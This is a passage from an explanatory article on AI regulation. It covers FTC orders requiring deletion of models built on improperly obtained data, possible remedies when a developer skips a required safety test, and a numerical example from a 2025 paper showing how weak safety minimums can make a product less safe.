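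In an early case, the FTC alleged that the photo app Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos after they closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and every model it had developed with them. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete algorithms built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition models trained on its customers' images.

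Nobody had to estimate the value of these models, and the FTC didn't need the power to take profits, which it lost in the AMG case. But all three firms settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete the models.

The reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a skipped evaluation. The developer may have trained its model lawfully and broken the law only by releasing it too soon. Its gain is then the head start, not the model. In the running example, deletion would destroy a model that might have cost $1 billion to train, when the gain was only $200 million. The developer would still keep the money it had already earned, and its customers could move to its next model.

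The FTC would also need a legal basis, because no federal law requires the test. It could accuse a developer of deception if the developer had publicly promised to test the model and hadn't. Courts require the FTC's orders to be reasonably related to the violation. An order to stop sales until the model passes the promised test would meet that standard more easily than an order to delete the model. The agency may also be reluctant to bring such cases. In December 2025, citing the administration's AI policy, it cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews.

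Deletion makes more sense if the late test shows that the model is too dangerous to release. The developer could never have sold it lawfully, so the whole model is a gain from the violation. A deletion order would have to cover later models trained on the model's outputs, as the Everalbum order covered anything built with the photos. Otherwise the developer could delete the model and keep most of its abilities in a later one.

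### When weak rules make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how weak safety rules can do harm. It models a developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the AI for one field, such as medicine. The developer first invests in the AI's performance and safety. The specialist can then improve both before selling the product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or for both.

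In this example with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and raising safety by x costs a company x². The example leaves out performance, which works separately. With no rules, each company raises safety by 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Together, they give the product a safety level of 0.5.

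If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach that level anyway. The developer's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves its cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
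|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 for the developer | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.3 for the developer, 0.6 for the specialist | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

In this example, a rule for the specialist alone backfires if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one just above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs for a broad class of cost functions, as long as both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Backfiring can happen when the regulator targets the specialist or both companies, but not when it targets only the developer.

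The last row shows the more hopeful result. With suitable minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more, because each can invest without worrying that the other will leave it all the work. Without the minimums, the two companies face the same prisoner's dilemma that keeps rival developers from slowing down together, even though they are partners.

On this account, the EU was right to put the duty to evaluate on the developer. The Omnibus delayed the act's rules for specialists' products in high-risk fields such as hiring until December 2027. If those rules require little, developers might leave more of the safety work to the specialists, though Article 55 would limit how much.

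The result assumes that safety is a single number everyone can observe and that the specialist can only add to it, although adapting a model can weaken its safeguards in practice. It also assumes there is only one developer, so nobody is racing to release first. Most importantly for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that a company either meets the minimum or stays out of the market. A developer that stands to gain $250 million and risks a $1 million fine could instead release the model without meeting the minimum and pay the fine.
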